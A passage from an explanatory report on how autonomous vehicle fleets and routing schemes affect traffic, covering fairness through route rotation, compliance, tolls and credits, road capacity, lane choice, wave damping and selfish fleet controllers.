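On most roads, travellers sent on the slower route would have longer trips than those on the faster route, and longer trips than if all drivers chose for themselves. On the two commuter roads from the earlier example, every trip takes 17.5 minutes when each of the 1,000 drivers chooses whichever road is faster. The average trip is shortest when 625 vehicles take A, in 16.25 minutes, and 375 take B, in 18.75 minutes. This saves an average of 19 seconds per trip, but travellers on B spend 2.5 minutes longer than those on A and 1.25 minutes longer than they did before.

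In a whole city, sharing the slow routes evenly among people who make the same trip may still leave them all worse off. Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair*, examined 2,078 pairs of origin and destination in a model of Barcelona. For 17.5% of the pairs, the average trip took longer at the optimum than at user equilibrium. For 80% of all the pairs, the slowest route took less than a minute longer than the fastest, and the largest gap was just under 10 minutes.

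### Taking turns

Hoffmann and colleagues propose that travellers take turns on the slow routes. Suppose three people make the same trip every day. If they choose routes independently, each trip takes 5 minutes. If a controller coordinates them, two trips take 3 minutes and one takes 6, which cuts the total from 15 minutes to 12. The traveller with the 6-minute trip would rather everyone chose independently, but rotating the routes over three days makes all three better off.

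| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller 1 | 6 min | 3 min | 3 min | 4 min |
| Traveller 2 | 3 min | 6 min | 3 min | 4 min |
| Traveller 3 | 3 min | 3 min | 6 min | 4 min |

They call such a schedule a Wardropian cycle because it meets both of Wardrop's criteria: the average travel time is as low as possible, and travel times are equal, though only over the whole cycle.

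Formally, each day's schedule is a daily assignment matrix, with a row for each traveller and a column for each route. An entry is 1 if the traveller takes that route and 0 otherwise. Each row adds up to 1 because each traveller takes one route, and column k adds up to Q_k, the number of vehicles on route k at the optimum. If both 3-minute trips use the same road, the rows on day 1 are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0), with the fast road in the first column. Swapping rows changes who takes the slow road but not how many vehicles use it, so travel times stay the same.

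An equalising cycle always exists. Put the Q travellers who make the same trip in a circle and, each day, give everyone the route that their neighbour had the day before. After Q days each traveller has taken route k exactly Q_k times, so everyone's average is

(Σ Q_k·t_k) / Q

where t_k is the travel time on route k. For a busy trip this could take years, but there are ways to shorten it. If all the Q_k have a common divisor M, travellers can move M places a day and finish in Q/M days. On the two commuter roads, the flows of 625 and 375 are both divisible by 125, so the cycle takes 8 days instead of 1,000, with five days on A and three on B.

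Splitting travellers into groups can shorten the cycle further. In an example with 18 travellers, 4 take 15 minutes, 6 take 14 and 8 take 9, for an average of 12. The greatest common divisor of 4, 6 and 8 is 2, which gives a 9-day cycle. But the four 15-minute trips and four of the 9-minute trips also average 12 minutes, so eight people can alternate between them. The other ten need only a 5-day cycle. Finding such groups is NP-hard in general.

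The paper also describes a greedy rule that needs no cycle. The controller tracks how much time each traveller has lost or gained relative to the average, and each day gives the fastest routes to those who have lost the most. In the example with three travellers, this produces the rotation in the table.

Giving the smallest deviations to the travellers with the largest running deviations minimizes inequity on the following day, if inequity means the average squared deviation. A traveller with a running deviation D whose next trip deviates by d will then have a squared deviation of D² + 2Dd + d². The totals of D² and d² are the same whoever takes which route, so the assignment affects only the total of D·d, which is lowest when the travellers with the largest D get the smallest d.

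#### Results in five networks

Hoffmann and colleagues report that moving from user equilibrium to the optimum in Barcelona saves 670 vehicle-hours, or 3% of travel time. The totals in their comparison of cities give a smaller saving of about 488 vehicle-hours, or 2.3%. With the common-divisor method, the median cycle takes 11 days, but 5% of cycles take more than 90 days and the longest takes 777 days.

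The greedy rule works faster. After 10 days, less than 7% of the initial inequity remained in Barcelona, Anaheim and Sioux Falls, although 16% remained in Eastern Massachusetts. The measure squares each deviation, so when 7% of the inequity remains, a typical deviation is still about a quarter of its original size.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the rule itself. The paper defines inequity by cumulative deviations, but in the three-traveller example that measure returns to its first-day value on day 4, so the steadily falling figures probably refer to average travel times. If so, assigning travellers to each day's routes at random would leave about 10% of the inequity after 10 days. The greedy rule does somewhat better than that in most of the networks but worse in Eastern Massachusetts.

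### Would anyone leave the rotation?

Hoffmann and colleagues define a cyclical user equilibrium as a state in which everyone making the same trip has the same average travel time over the whole cycle, and this average is shorter than at ordinary user equilibrium. Nobody then wants to swap places with another traveller or return to the ordinary equilibrium.

Even when a rotation makes everyone better off, each traveller can gain by leaving it while the others stay. If everyone in Pigou's example joins a rotation, they average 45 minutes instead of 60. A single person who leaves and always takes the fast road gets there in 30, because one departure doesn't bring back the old traffic pattern. The rotation fails if enough people do this.

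Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that a traveller can save time by disobeying on a slow day, and mention monitoring and expulsion as possible responses. They consider penalties optional because everyone can benefit from the scheme. But expulsion would do little to deter someone who could then take the fast road every day. *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing* (2025) describes a planner that monitors which human drivers ignore their assigned routes and adjusts its strategy accordingly. Such monitoring might work, but it would be far more intrusive than managing a fleet.

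Rotating passengers between slow and fast routes is easier in an autonomous fleet because they can't change route on a slow day. They can still switch to another operator, though, and most of the traffic may be outside the fleet. In Pigou's example, a fleet with a share of 50% or less puts all its vehicles on the slow road, so rotation can't help its passengers. With a 60% share, the fleet puts five sixths of its vehicles on the slow road. Its passengers average 55 minutes if they rotate, while human drivers always take 30. Rotation divides the slow trips fairly within the fleet, but people outside it get most of the benefit of the routing.

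For trips that take longer on average at the optimum, Hoffmann and colleagues propose a different optimum, in which the average travel time between any origin and destination can be no longer than at user equilibrium. They leave the computation to later work because the constraint makes the problem non-convex and hard to solve. A rotation can also start from any other division of traffic. A controller could first exclude very slow routes, increasing total travel time a little so that nobody has an extremely slow day.

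#### Irregular trips and urgent days

Exact cycles work only if the same people make the same trip every day of the cycle, with the same travel times. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that ordinary fluctuations make this impossible. The greedy rule works better under these conditions because it needs only each traveller's record, and it can include people who travel rarely. But a visitor who makes one trip and gets the slow route never gets a fast one in return, and somebody who commutes two days a week would need more than five weeks to complete an 11-day cycle. A taxi fleet would also have to keep a record for each passenger rather than each vehicle.

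Equal averages are fair only if it doesn't matter which days are slow. An extra ten minutes matters much more before a job interview than on an ordinary morning. The order of slow and fast days also matters, since in the table above, traveller 1 is behind the average for the first two days of every cycle, while traveller 3 is ahead. Changing people's positions between cycles would even this out. A controller can also order the routes within a cycle so that, after n days, everyone's average is within (t_max − t_min)/n of the overall average, where t_max and t_min are the longest and shortest trips. If those differ by 6 minutes, everyone's average is within a minute of the overall average after six days.

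All of this assumes that two vehicles can swap routes without changing anyone else's travel time. That is true in a static model but may not be true on real roads with queues.

### Roads reserved for the fleet

A city could compensate vehicles routed for everyone's benefit by letting them use roads closed to human drivers. In *Network traffic management via exclusive roads for altruistic vehicles*, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines promising plans, chooses which road links to reserve for the fleet. For each plan, the model computes the equilibrium between a fleet that tries to minimise everyone's travel time and human drivers who must keep off the reserved links. The algorithm looks for the plan that makes travel costs most similar across the routes the fleet uses. With the best plans, the average fleet vehicle had a lower travel cost than the average human driver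 across networks with different structures and levels of demand.

In Pigou's example, reserving a road can completely reverse who bears the burden. Without reserved roads, a social fleet with a 20% share takes the slow road for 60 minutes, while human drivers take 48. If the city reserves the fast road for the fleet, fleet passengers take 12 minutes and human drivers take 60. Total travel time is the same in both cases, and nobody is worse off than before the fleet arrived.

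Human drivers avoid a loss only because extra traffic does not slow the slower road. If the city reserved road A for 100 fleet vehicles in the commuter example, the other 900 vehicles would have to use road B. Their trips would take 24 minutes instead of 17.5, and total travel time would rise by 30%. The search for reserved links does not directly prevent this, because it is designed to equalise the fleet's travel costs rather than to reduce the total. A reservation is easiest to justify on a road that would have little traffic anyway, or when the fleet is large enough to fill the road.

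### Adapting routes to trust

*TASR* gives the slow routes to the people most likely to accept them. Each group's trust is the probability that its travellers follow advice. The algorithm computes the optimum and assigns its routes from fastest to slowest, starting with the least trusting groups. Travellers who always comply get whatever routes are left. After each trip, travellers compare their time with that of the route they would have chosen themselves, and their trust rises or falls by a fixed step.

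On a small part of the Sioux Falls network, this reduced travel time by less than 0.2% compared with the next-best strategy, or about two seconds on a 19-minute trip. On a map of Sydney, the reduction was 10–12%, but results varied by about that much from run to run. In a test on the Sioux Falls network, travellers who began with 50% trust reached full trust after about 12 trips, or 23 in heavier traffic. They reached it sooner with largest latency first in both cases.

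The method may keep doubtful travellers in the scheme, but it gives loyal ones slower trips, and they would have good reason to become less loyal if they found out. Hiding the sacrifice has a similar weakness. *Adaptive Incentive-Compatible Navigational Route Recommendations in Urban Transportation Networks* mentions a proposal to distort traffic information strategically so that drivers looking for the fastest route end up helping the network. Drivers who discovered this would probably stop believing the information.

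### Payments, tolls and credits

Payments can even out the burden in one day, while a rotation takes several. If everyone in Pigou's example takes part, each traveller on the fast road could pay somebody on the slow road the value of 15 minutes. Counting the payment, both trips are then equivalent to 45 minutes of travel, the same as the average in a rotation. People in a hurry could pay for the fast road, and people with time to spare could earn money on the slow one. Hoffmann and colleagues object that the rich would buy the faster routes every day while others could not afford them.

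With tolls, who benefits depends on how the revenue is used. In Pigou's example, the toll that produces the optimum is worth 30 minutes of travel time. Drivers on the fast road save 30 minutes but pay a toll worth the same, and drivers on the slow road save nothing, so neither group is better off than at user equilibrium. The whole benefit is in the toll revenue. If the government returns it in equal shares, everyone again ends up with the equivalent of a 45-minute trip.

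*Optimal Tolling for Multitype Mixed Autonomous Traffic Networks* (2020) designs tolls for networks where several types of vehicle affect traffic differently, and proves that these tolls make the optimum the only equilibrium. Tolls on a road are prohibitively high for vehicle types that should stay off it, while types that share the road have the same combined cost of time and toll. This makes the tolled trips equally expensive, but it doesn't determine who receives the revenue.

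Instead of money, travellers could spend credits on fast routes and earn them on slow ones. Hoffmann and colleagues think that mobility credits and "karma", credits that people cannot trade, would both be compatible with Wardropian cycles. Karma would let people save credits for urgent days, although the researchers caution that it reaches the system optimum only if its designers tune the auctions well. If travellers can sell mobility credits for cash, the rich regain their advantage.

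When the fleet is only part of the traffic, the money to compensate its delayed passengers has to come from outside the fleet. A small fleet that takes the slow road in Pigou's example helps only human drivers, and its operator can't collect from them. A city could charge human drivers, or fleet operators that route selfishly, and pass the money on to the delayed passengers.

### How much extra time people accept

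If Barcelona is typical, most slow trips would be less than a minute longer than the fast ones, and surveys suggest that people would accept considerably more. In *University Commuters' Travel Behavior and Route Switching Under Travel Information* (2026), 86% of 37 drivers and motorcyclists in the Greek city of Volos were willing to add up to 5 minutes to their trip to relieve congestion. Most were students recruited on a university campus in December 2019. In TU Delft's *How do Royal Dutch Touring Club ANWB panellists feel about social routing*, six in ten of the 500 members of a Dutch motoring club's panel were willing to drive a slightly longer route. The survey proposed a short detour once a week to reduce traffic jams for everyone, an arrangement close to a rotation.

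People are less willing to take a slower route when they are driving than when they answer a survey. Vosough and Roncoli (2024), in *Achieving social routing via navigation apps*, asked 66 drivers in Helsinki and Amsterdam about an imaginary 20-minute commute. In every scenario, at least 93% said they would take a longer route for the benefit of the city. Then 36 people used a real navigation app that offered both the fastest route and a "social" one. They chose the social route for 47% of requests in Helsinki and 62% in Amsterdam. Even when it took at most 10% longer than the fastest route, they chose it only about 60% of the time. The social routes they chose took 3.6 minutes longer on average.

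The app's detours avoided residential areas and school zones, so the results may not apply to detours that save other drivers time. The sample was also small, and only 29 of the 452 requests came from Amsterdam.

In Vosough and Roncoli's survey, 48% of drivers said they would accept a detour of 5 minutes or more when offered only information about the benefits of avoiding residential areas. With a reward of €1, 83% said they would. The app did not offer payments, so it is unknown whether real drivers would respond as strongly. Rewards could also be expensive relative to the time they save. Paying €1 to each of the 375 travellers on road B in the commuter example would cost €72 for every hour of travel time saved, although many might accept such a short delay for less. Vosough and Roncoli also warn that rewards could attract people from other means of transport into cars.

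It is less clear how quickly willingness falls as detours get longer. According to Vosough and Roncoli's summary of the survey in *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum*, 80% of travellers would comply when the recommended route took 10% longer than the fastest one. The share fell almost steadily as detours lengthened, then dropped sharply beyond 30%. *Travelers' compliance with social routing advice* (2018) compared stated intentions with real choices and found that the size of the sacrifice mattered less than expected. Drivers who complied mainly wanted to help traffic flow, and those who refused mainly cited the traffic conditions they perceived. That experiment was also very small, and its detours were only 2 to 7 minutes.

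How a scheme treats its participants may matter as much as its effect on travel times. *Give and take* (2023) studied people's intentions to join hypothetical schemes and found that those with strong views about fairness preferred one that also benefited its participants. It concludes that such a scheme would be harder to set up than one based on pure sacrifice, but probably more viable in the long run. This supports rotating the slow routes among passengers and sharing toll revenue, rather than asking the same passengers to take slow routes every day.

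The people asked in all of these studies were drivers, not passengers in autonomous vehicles. Passengers can read or work during a detour, so they may mind it less, but they may resent a delay more if a company chose it for them. An operator could begin with diversions like those in Google's experiment, where the alternative routes took about as long. Arora and Kreidieh point out that drivers benefited whether or not they used the app.

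## Steering traffic through gaps, lanes and speeds

An autonomous vehicle can also affect the drivers around it without changing its route. It can follow the vehicle in front more closely than a human driver would, stay in a lane that others would leave, or hold a steady speed in stop-and-go traffic. Its passengers avoid a detour but may still lose a little time.

### Shorter gaps and road capacity

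If each vehicle passes a point two seconds after the one in front, a lane carries 1,800 vehicles an hour. If autonomous vehicles can follow at one second, a lane with nothing else in it carries 3,600. In a mixed lane, capacity depends on the average gap. Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, use the formula

C(α) = mM / (αm + (1 − α)M)

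where m is the road's capacity with human drivers only, M is its capacity with autonomous vehicles only, and α is the autonomous share of the traffic on it.

In the formula, as in the travel-time function that Kolarich and Mehr used, an autonomous vehicle keeps a short gap behind any vehicle. If it can do so only behind another autonomous vehicle, and vehicles are in random order, a fraction α² of the gaps are short. The table shows both cases for a road where M is twice m.

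| Autonomous share | Extra capacity, short gap behind any vehicle | Extra capacity, short gap only behind autonomous vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 33% | 14% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

### When extra capacity makes trips longer

Mehr and Horowitz study total travel time when every vehicle, autonomous or not, takes its own fastest route. They prove that replacing human drivers with autonomous vehicles never increases total travel time if all traffic has the same origin and destination and every road gains capacity in the same proportion. The replacement is then like removing traffic, which cannot make the remaining trips longer in such a network.

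The guarantee fails if some roads gain more than others from autonomous vehicles. Mehr and Horowitz show this on the network from Braess's paradox, again with six units of traffic. Human drivers quickly clog the connecting link, but autonomous vehicles pass through it easily. With human drivers only, few people use the link and total travel time is 504.3. When 10% of the traffic is autonomous, those vehicles take the link, crowd both narrow roads and raise the total to 518.6. Every trip takes 2.8% longer, including those of the autonomous vehicles.

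The paper gives the connecting link a capacity of 0.5 with human drivers, but these totals fit a capacity of 0.02. With 0.5, the total still rises, but only from 544.8 to 547.0. The harm also depends on which vehicles use the link. If the autonomous vehicles stay on the original routes and a few human drivers use the link, as before, no driver can save time by switching and the total remains at 504.3.

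In a second version, every road gains capacity, but the connecting link gains far more than the others. Total travel time is then higher when all vehicles are autonomous than when none are.

Autonomous vehicles can also cause harm when only some travellers have them. In another example, 17 vehicles travel from A to B, 90 from B to C, and 20 from A to C, either directly or through B. Only the A–B travellers switch to autonomous vehicles, which take up a quarter of the usual space. The A–B road speeds up, so more A–C drivers go through B and slow the B–C road.

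| Trip | Vehicles | Travel time before | Travel time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 17 | 18 | 9.5 |
| B to C | 90 | 91 | 95.25 |
| A to C | 20 | 109 | 104.75 |

Total travel time rises by 1.4%, because the 90 B–C drivers lose more time than everyone else saves. Mehr and Horowitz suggest that A–B might be a rich neighbourhood where people buy autonomous vehicles first. Their numbers show that the A–C drivers save time, although they write that travellers on the other trips are delayed.

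When every road gains capacity in the same proportion, they prove that autonomous vehicles can multiply total travel time by at most 4/3 if travel time grows linearly with traffic, or 2.15 if it grows with the fourth power. They don't know whether the increase can reach these limits. A controller that routes the autonomous vehicles could avoid the harm in these examples, for instance by keeping them off the connecting link. The version of SCALE for compact vehicles is one simple way to route such a fleet.

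### Roads that can jam

In the models so far, each mix and volume of traffic gives a road one travel time. But a real road can carry 20 vehicles a minute with a few vehicles moving fast or with many crawling. *Altruistic Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2018) includes both cases in a model of parallel roads. Up to a road's maximum flow, everyone drives at the normal speed. If more vehicles crowd onto the road, it jams, so fewer get through per minute and each takes longer. Autonomous vehicles raise the maximum flow because they need shorter gaps.

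Such a network can have several user equilibria, some much slower than others. Bıyık and colleagues simulated two residential roads that take 90 and 226 seconds when traffic flows freely. Each minute 36 vehicles arrive, slightly more than the short road can carry, and half of them are autonomous.

| State of traffic | Vehicles on the roads at any time | Mean trip (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed user equilibrium | 297 | 495 |
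| Best user equilibrium | 136 | 226 |
| Best state with willing autonomous users | 69 | 114 |

In the best user equilibrium, the short road is jammed just enough to take as long as the long one, so every trip lasts 226 seconds. In the last row, users of autonomous vehicles accept trips up to 2.5 times as long as the quickest available. About 28% of them take the long road, which keeps the short road free-flowing for everyone else. Those who do still travel for 226 seconds, the same as in the best user equilibrium.

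Bıyık and colleagues report a fourfold reduction, from the first row to the last, but only the second halving comes from people's willingness to take a longer route. The first halving requires traffic to leave the jammed state, and Bıyık and colleagues leave open how a planner would achieve that.

Users' willingness to accept longer trips helped much less in a simulation with four roads, where three quarters of the vehicles were autonomous. The mean trip took 374 seconds in a jammed user equilibrium and 125 seconds in the best one. It fell to 107 seconds when autonomous users accepted trips up to 25% longer than the quickest, and to 104 seconds when they accepted trips up to 50% longer.

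In theory, a small sacrifice by autonomous vehicle users can prevent long delays for everyone. In one example, three roads take 10, 11 and 60 minutes in free flow. Human drivers exactly fill the first, and autonomous vehicles exactly fill the second. If the autonomous users accept the extra minute, nobody travels for more than 11 minutes. If they don't, some of them move to the first road and jam it, so it carries fewer vehicles than before. The second road doesn't have room for all the displaced traffic, so some has to take the third. At equilibrium, every trip lasts 60 minutes. The example assumes that traffic exactly matches the capacity of the first two roads, so it shows a risk for roads near their limit rather than a typical case.

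### Choosing lanes at a weaving ramp

A controller can also choose lanes. Wang and colleagues study a weaving ramp, a stretch of motorway where vehicles from an on-ramp cross the paths of vehicles heading for a nearby off-ramp. In their model, through traffic in the lane beside the ramps can stay there among the merging vehicles or move to the inner lane.

Too many human drivers move to the inner lane to avoid merging traffic, which slows that lane and gets in the way of vehicles crossing from it to the exit. The controller, acting as leader, therefore keeps its vehicles in the outer lane, expecting human drivers to respond.

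At first, human drivers cancel the whole benefit by moving out of the lane. Suppose 60% of drivers would stay in the lane if there were no fleet. If a fleet with a 20% share keeps all its vehicles there, human drivers move out until those who stay make up only 40% of the traffic, and the lanes carry the same traffic as before. The number of vehicles that stay starts to rise only when the fleet's share exceeds 60%, because by then no human drivers are left in the lane to move out. Delay then falls until the fleet is large enough to supply the best number of staying vehicles by itself.

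In Wang and colleagues' main numerical example, delay begins to fall at a fleet share of about 60% and is lowest near 70%. These are shares of only the through vehicles in the lane beside the ramps, so a controller that could choose which vehicles to control would need a smaller share of all traffic. In another example, where drivers and autonomous vehicles differ in the weight they give to others' interests, delay begins to fall near 75%.

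Between the two thresholds, the improvement leaves the fleet's own vehicles considerably worse off. Beyond the second threshold this disadvantage shrinks, because the controller can send some vehicles to the inner lane.

In *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps*, Paul, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 vehicles that gradually learn which lane to choose, and found the same pattern. They also measured inequality in delay with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all vehicles are delayed equally and close to 1 when one vehicle bears all the delay. It was about 0.014 for a fully altruistic fleet and 0.009 for fleets with mixed preferences. Full altruism concentrates the delay somewhat more, but both figures are very low.

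All of this evidence comes from models and simulation. Wang and colleagues fitted their model to 415 simulated cases with human drivers, and it predicted further cases to within about 2%. This accuracy supports the model's description of human lane choice, but not its predictions about the effect of a fleet. They say the model suits flowing traffic and may not capture queues, which are the main reason to worry about weaving ramps.

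Which lane an altruistic vehicle should take to help traffic depends on the junction. *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions* (2021) considers an on-ramp with no off-ramp beside it, where too many drivers stay in the lane that others are trying to enter. An altruistic vehicle helps there by moving out of that lane. A controller that applied the weaving-ramp rule at every junction could make traffic worse at some of them.

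### Holding a steady speed

In dense traffic, one driver braking lightly can bring vehicles further back to a standstill. Each following driver reacts a little late and brakes harder than the one ahead, and a stop-and-go wave travels backwards along the road. Drivers accelerate as they leave the wave, then brake again at the next one.

A single vehicle can interrupt this by holding a steady speed instead of copying the vehicle in front. Suppose the leader repeatedly drives at 10 metres per second for 20 seconds, then at 2 metres per second for 20 seconds, averaging 6 metres per second. A controlled vehicle behind it drives at a constant 6 metres per second. The gap grows by 80 metres while the leader is fast and shrinks by 80 metres while it is slow, so the controlled vehicle never has to brake and the vehicles behind it can also drive steadily. At worst, it is about 13 seconds behind where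 it would have been if it had stayed close to the leader, and it catches up by the end of each cycle.

Preventing traffic disturbances from growing requires a long gap, whereas extra capacity comes from short ones, so a lone autonomous vehicle can't fully provide both benefits at once. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) cites research showing that standard adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, does not stop disturbances from growing.

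#### The ring-road experiment

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2018) first demonstrated the method with real cars in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. They used 21 cars, one of which could control its own speed, on a single-lane circular track 260 metres round. The other drivers were told to close gaps while driving safely, but did not know the purpose of the experiment.

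With human drivers in control of every car, a wave appeared after 79 seconds. The automatic controller then took over the speed of one car, and the wave faded. The controller worked best with a target speed of 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h). *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the wave returned once the human driver resumed control. In another run, a trained driver imitated the controller, since the method does not depend on who or what is driving. A third run used 22 cars to check that the result did not depend on having exactly 21.

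The controlled car made up just under 5% of the traffic, but the track was unusually favourable because no other car could overtake it or cut in front of it, and all the others were in line behind it.

#### One hundred vehicles on Interstate 24

The next test took place in ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, a motorway that carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. Four universities, working with Nissan and the state's transport department, ran 100 specially equipped cars there from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* says the cars were partially autonomous and used various control algorithms. The project aimed to make motorway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient.

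In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) expected the controlled cars to make up 1–3% of traffic, so each would have 30 to 100 human drivers around it. A central server estimated traffic conditions further along the road and sent out target speeds, and each car's controller decided how closely to follow them. According to Caltrans' *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles(CAV) In California*, a good controller has to balance following the planned speed against the risk of falling too far behind traffic.

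Hayat and colleagues designed the controller for one of the 100 cars. It calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest:

- one that keeps the car below a safe speed;
- one that moves it towards the target speed;
- one that responds to the vehicle in front as gently as safety allows.

The safe speed is

v_safe = √(2a(h − s + v²/(2b)))

where h is the gap, s is a minimum distance, v is the leader's speed, and a and b are the strongest braking that the car and its leader can manage. Below this speed, the car can stop in time even if its leader brakes as hard as possible. If the server's information is missing, the target is the leader's average speed over roughly the length of one wave, plus a term that closes an overly large gap. In the example above, that average is 6 metres per second.

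Roadside cameras recorded the surrounding traffic during the morning rush hour on 16 November. Over the 1.4 km behind the car, the variance of vehicle speeds was 50% lower than in front of it, so typical deviations from the average speed were about 29% smaller. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 metres behind the car, and oscillations reappeared at around 600 metres.

This evidence comes from an open road, but it concerns only one car. Comparing the traffic ahead of the car with the traffic behind it can't fully rule out that the waves would have weakened anyway. The comparison also measures smoothness rather than travel time, and drivers may use less fuel and brake less often without arriving any earlier.

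If vehicles in slow traffic are about 30 metres apart, 600 metres of one lane holds 20 of them. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) also reports that one equipped vehicle could influence up to 20 cars, and the ring road had 20 other cars. Keeping every lane smooth might therefore take about one controlled vehicle in 20, or 5% of traffic. This rough estimate suggests that the 1–3% share in the Nashville test would leave gaps between the smoothed stretches.

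Much of the other evidence comes from simulations. In *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed leaders whose movements came from recorded traffic. Its speed oscillated 54% less than a human driver's would have. The benefit faded with distance, as on Interstate 24, from 28% for the next vehicle to between 8% and 17% for those further back. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a controller on recorded Interstate 24 traffic and reports notable fuel savings even with few controlled vehicles. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) estimates how far emissions could fall if driving were smoother, using more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories from 2024 recordings of the same road.

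#### A sacrifice that is often repaid

A passenger in a wave-damping car, unlike one sent by a slower route, falls only a few seconds behind and usually catches up when traffic ahead slows. In the 2020 simulation, the controlled car had the same average speed as a human driver. Wave damping also gives passengers a smoother ride and saves the operator fuel, so even a selfish operator might choose it.

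The main risk to the passengers is that other drivers will cut into the gap. At a normal following distance, each driver who cuts in and stays there delays the passengers by about two seconds.

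## Fleets that serve their operator

An operator that cares only about its own passengers may still leave space on a crowded road for other people. Its vehicles delay one another as well as everyone else, so a controller that minimises the fleet's total travel time may spread them across different routes.

The selfish controller compares routes by t + f·t′, where t is the travel time on a link and f is the number of fleet vehicles there. It counts the delay to the rest of the fleet but not the delay to human drivers. The selfish rule is therefore close to the human drivers' rule on a road with few fleet vehicles, and the same as the social rule on a road with only fleet vehicles.

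In Pigou's example, the slow road takes one hour and the fast road takes x hours, where x is the share of all traffic using it. All human drivers use the fast road. If a fleet makes up a share α of traffic and puts an amount f on the fast road, the trip there takes 1 − α + f hours. One more fleet vehicle would add 1 − α + 2f hours to the fleet's total travel time on the fast road, or 1 hour on the slow road. These are equal when f = α/2, so the controller sends half its vehicles down each road.

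Total travel time is then (1 − α/2)² + α/2, which falls from 1 with no fleet to the optimum of 0.75 when the fleet carries all the traffic. In this example, a selfish controller chooses the same routes as a benevolent one that follows SCALE, so a 20% share again gives a total of 0.91.

Whatever the fleet's share of traffic, a human driver saves twice as much time as the average fleet passenger, because half the fleet's passengers still take the slow road. Passengers who cared only about travel time would therefore do better to drive themselves.

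### Thresholds on parallel roads

Even a small fleet helps in Pigou's example, because no human drivers use the slow road. When human drivers use both roads, they can cancel the fleet's effect.

On the two commuter roads from earlier, A takes 10 + 0.01q minutes and B takes 15 + 0.01q. If all 1,000 drivers choose the faster road, 750 take A, 250 take B and every trip lasts 17.5 minutes. The table shows what happens when a selfish fleet replaces some of these drivers and the rest keep choosing the faster road.

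| Fleet vehicles | Fleet on A and B | Human trip (min) | Mean fleet trip (min) | Total for all 1,000 (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 and 200 | 17.50 | 17.50 | 17,500 |
| 600 | 325 and 275 | 17.25 | 17.48 | 17,387.5 |
| 800 | 475 and 325 | 16.75 | 17.36 | 17,237.5 |
| 1,000 | 625 and 375 | – | 17.19 | 17,187.5 |

A fleet of up to 500 vehicles changes nobody's travel time. The controller splits its vehicles evenly between the roads, and human drivers adjust until there are again 750 vehicles on A and 250 on B. With a larger fleet, no human drivers are left on B to move to A, so A gets faster.

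Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024), in *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, prove a general version of this threshold for networks with one origin and one destination. If, at some fleet share, the fleet uses only routes that human drivers also use, then replacing some of its vehicles with human drivers, in the same proportion on every route, doesn't change travel times. The human drivers are therefore still on the fastest routes. The fleet's routes also remain the best by its own rule, because they were already the best both with and without the delay term. Total travel time is therefore the same at every smaller share, including zero.

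Toso and colleagues also prove that, on parallel roads, neither total travel time nor human drivers' travel time rises as a selfish fleet's share grows. They cite polynomials up to the third power as suitable travel-time functions. The BPR formula uses the fourth power, and it violates one of the proof's conditions on any road where the fleet makes up two thirds or more of the traffic. The result may still hold there, but their proof doesn't cover that case.

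### Shifting delay onto other drivers

In a city, one road may carry mostly a fleet's own vehicles while another carries mostly human drivers who have no alternative. The fleet can then save itself time by moving vehicles onto the second road, where they mostly delay other people. Battifarano and Qian (2023), in *The Impact of Optimized Fleets in Transportation Networks*, call the resulting increase in total travel time the "fleet optimality paradox".

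Suppose a fleet makes 200 trips. Half of them must use road S, and the other half can use either S or road H. Human drivers make another 600 trips, all of which must use H. Road S takes 8 + 0.06q minutes and H takes 8 + 0.02q, where q is the number of vehicles on that road. If each vehicle took its own fastest route, all 200 fleet vehicles would use S and both roads would take 20 minutes. This split is also the system optimum.

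When all the fleet's vehicles are on S, one more vehicle there adds 32 minutes to the fleet's total travel time, 20 for the vehicle itself and 12 for the rest of the fleet. On H it would add only 20 minutes, because it would delay only human drivers. The controller therefore moves vehicles to H, and the fleet's total is lowest when it has moved 75. Road S then takes 15.5 minutes and H takes 21.5. The fleet saves 450 minutes, human drivers lose 900, and travel time for the fleet and human drivers combined rises by 2.8%.

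Battifarano and Qian's own example shows the same effect, but it is tiny. A fleet with 23% of the traffic cuts its own total from 168.00 to 167.95 and raises everyone's from 959.63 to 959.70. They leave open whether the harm has a limit.

The harm depends on human drivers having no alternative. If 100 of the 600 drivers on H could also use S, they would take the places the fleet left on S. Travel times on both roads would return to 20 minutes, and the fleet would gain nothing. A fleet can also gain at the expense of drivers who could switch but stay on a slower road out of habit, as the small selfish fleets did in the earlier simulations.

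Selfish fleets can also do less harm to traffic than social ones. In the earlier network with 200 vehicles and a 29-minute bypass, a social fleet of 100 that treated human traffic as fixed raised total travel time from 4,000 to 4,900 minutes. A selfish fleet of the same size would leave traffic as it was. Putting one more fleet vehicle on either original route adds about 25 minutes to the fleet's total travel time, 20 for that vehicle and 5 for the other fleet vehicles on the route, which is less than the 29 minutes the bypass takes. The selfish fleet would start using the bypass only if it had more than 180 of the 200 vehicles.

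### How large a selfish fleet must be

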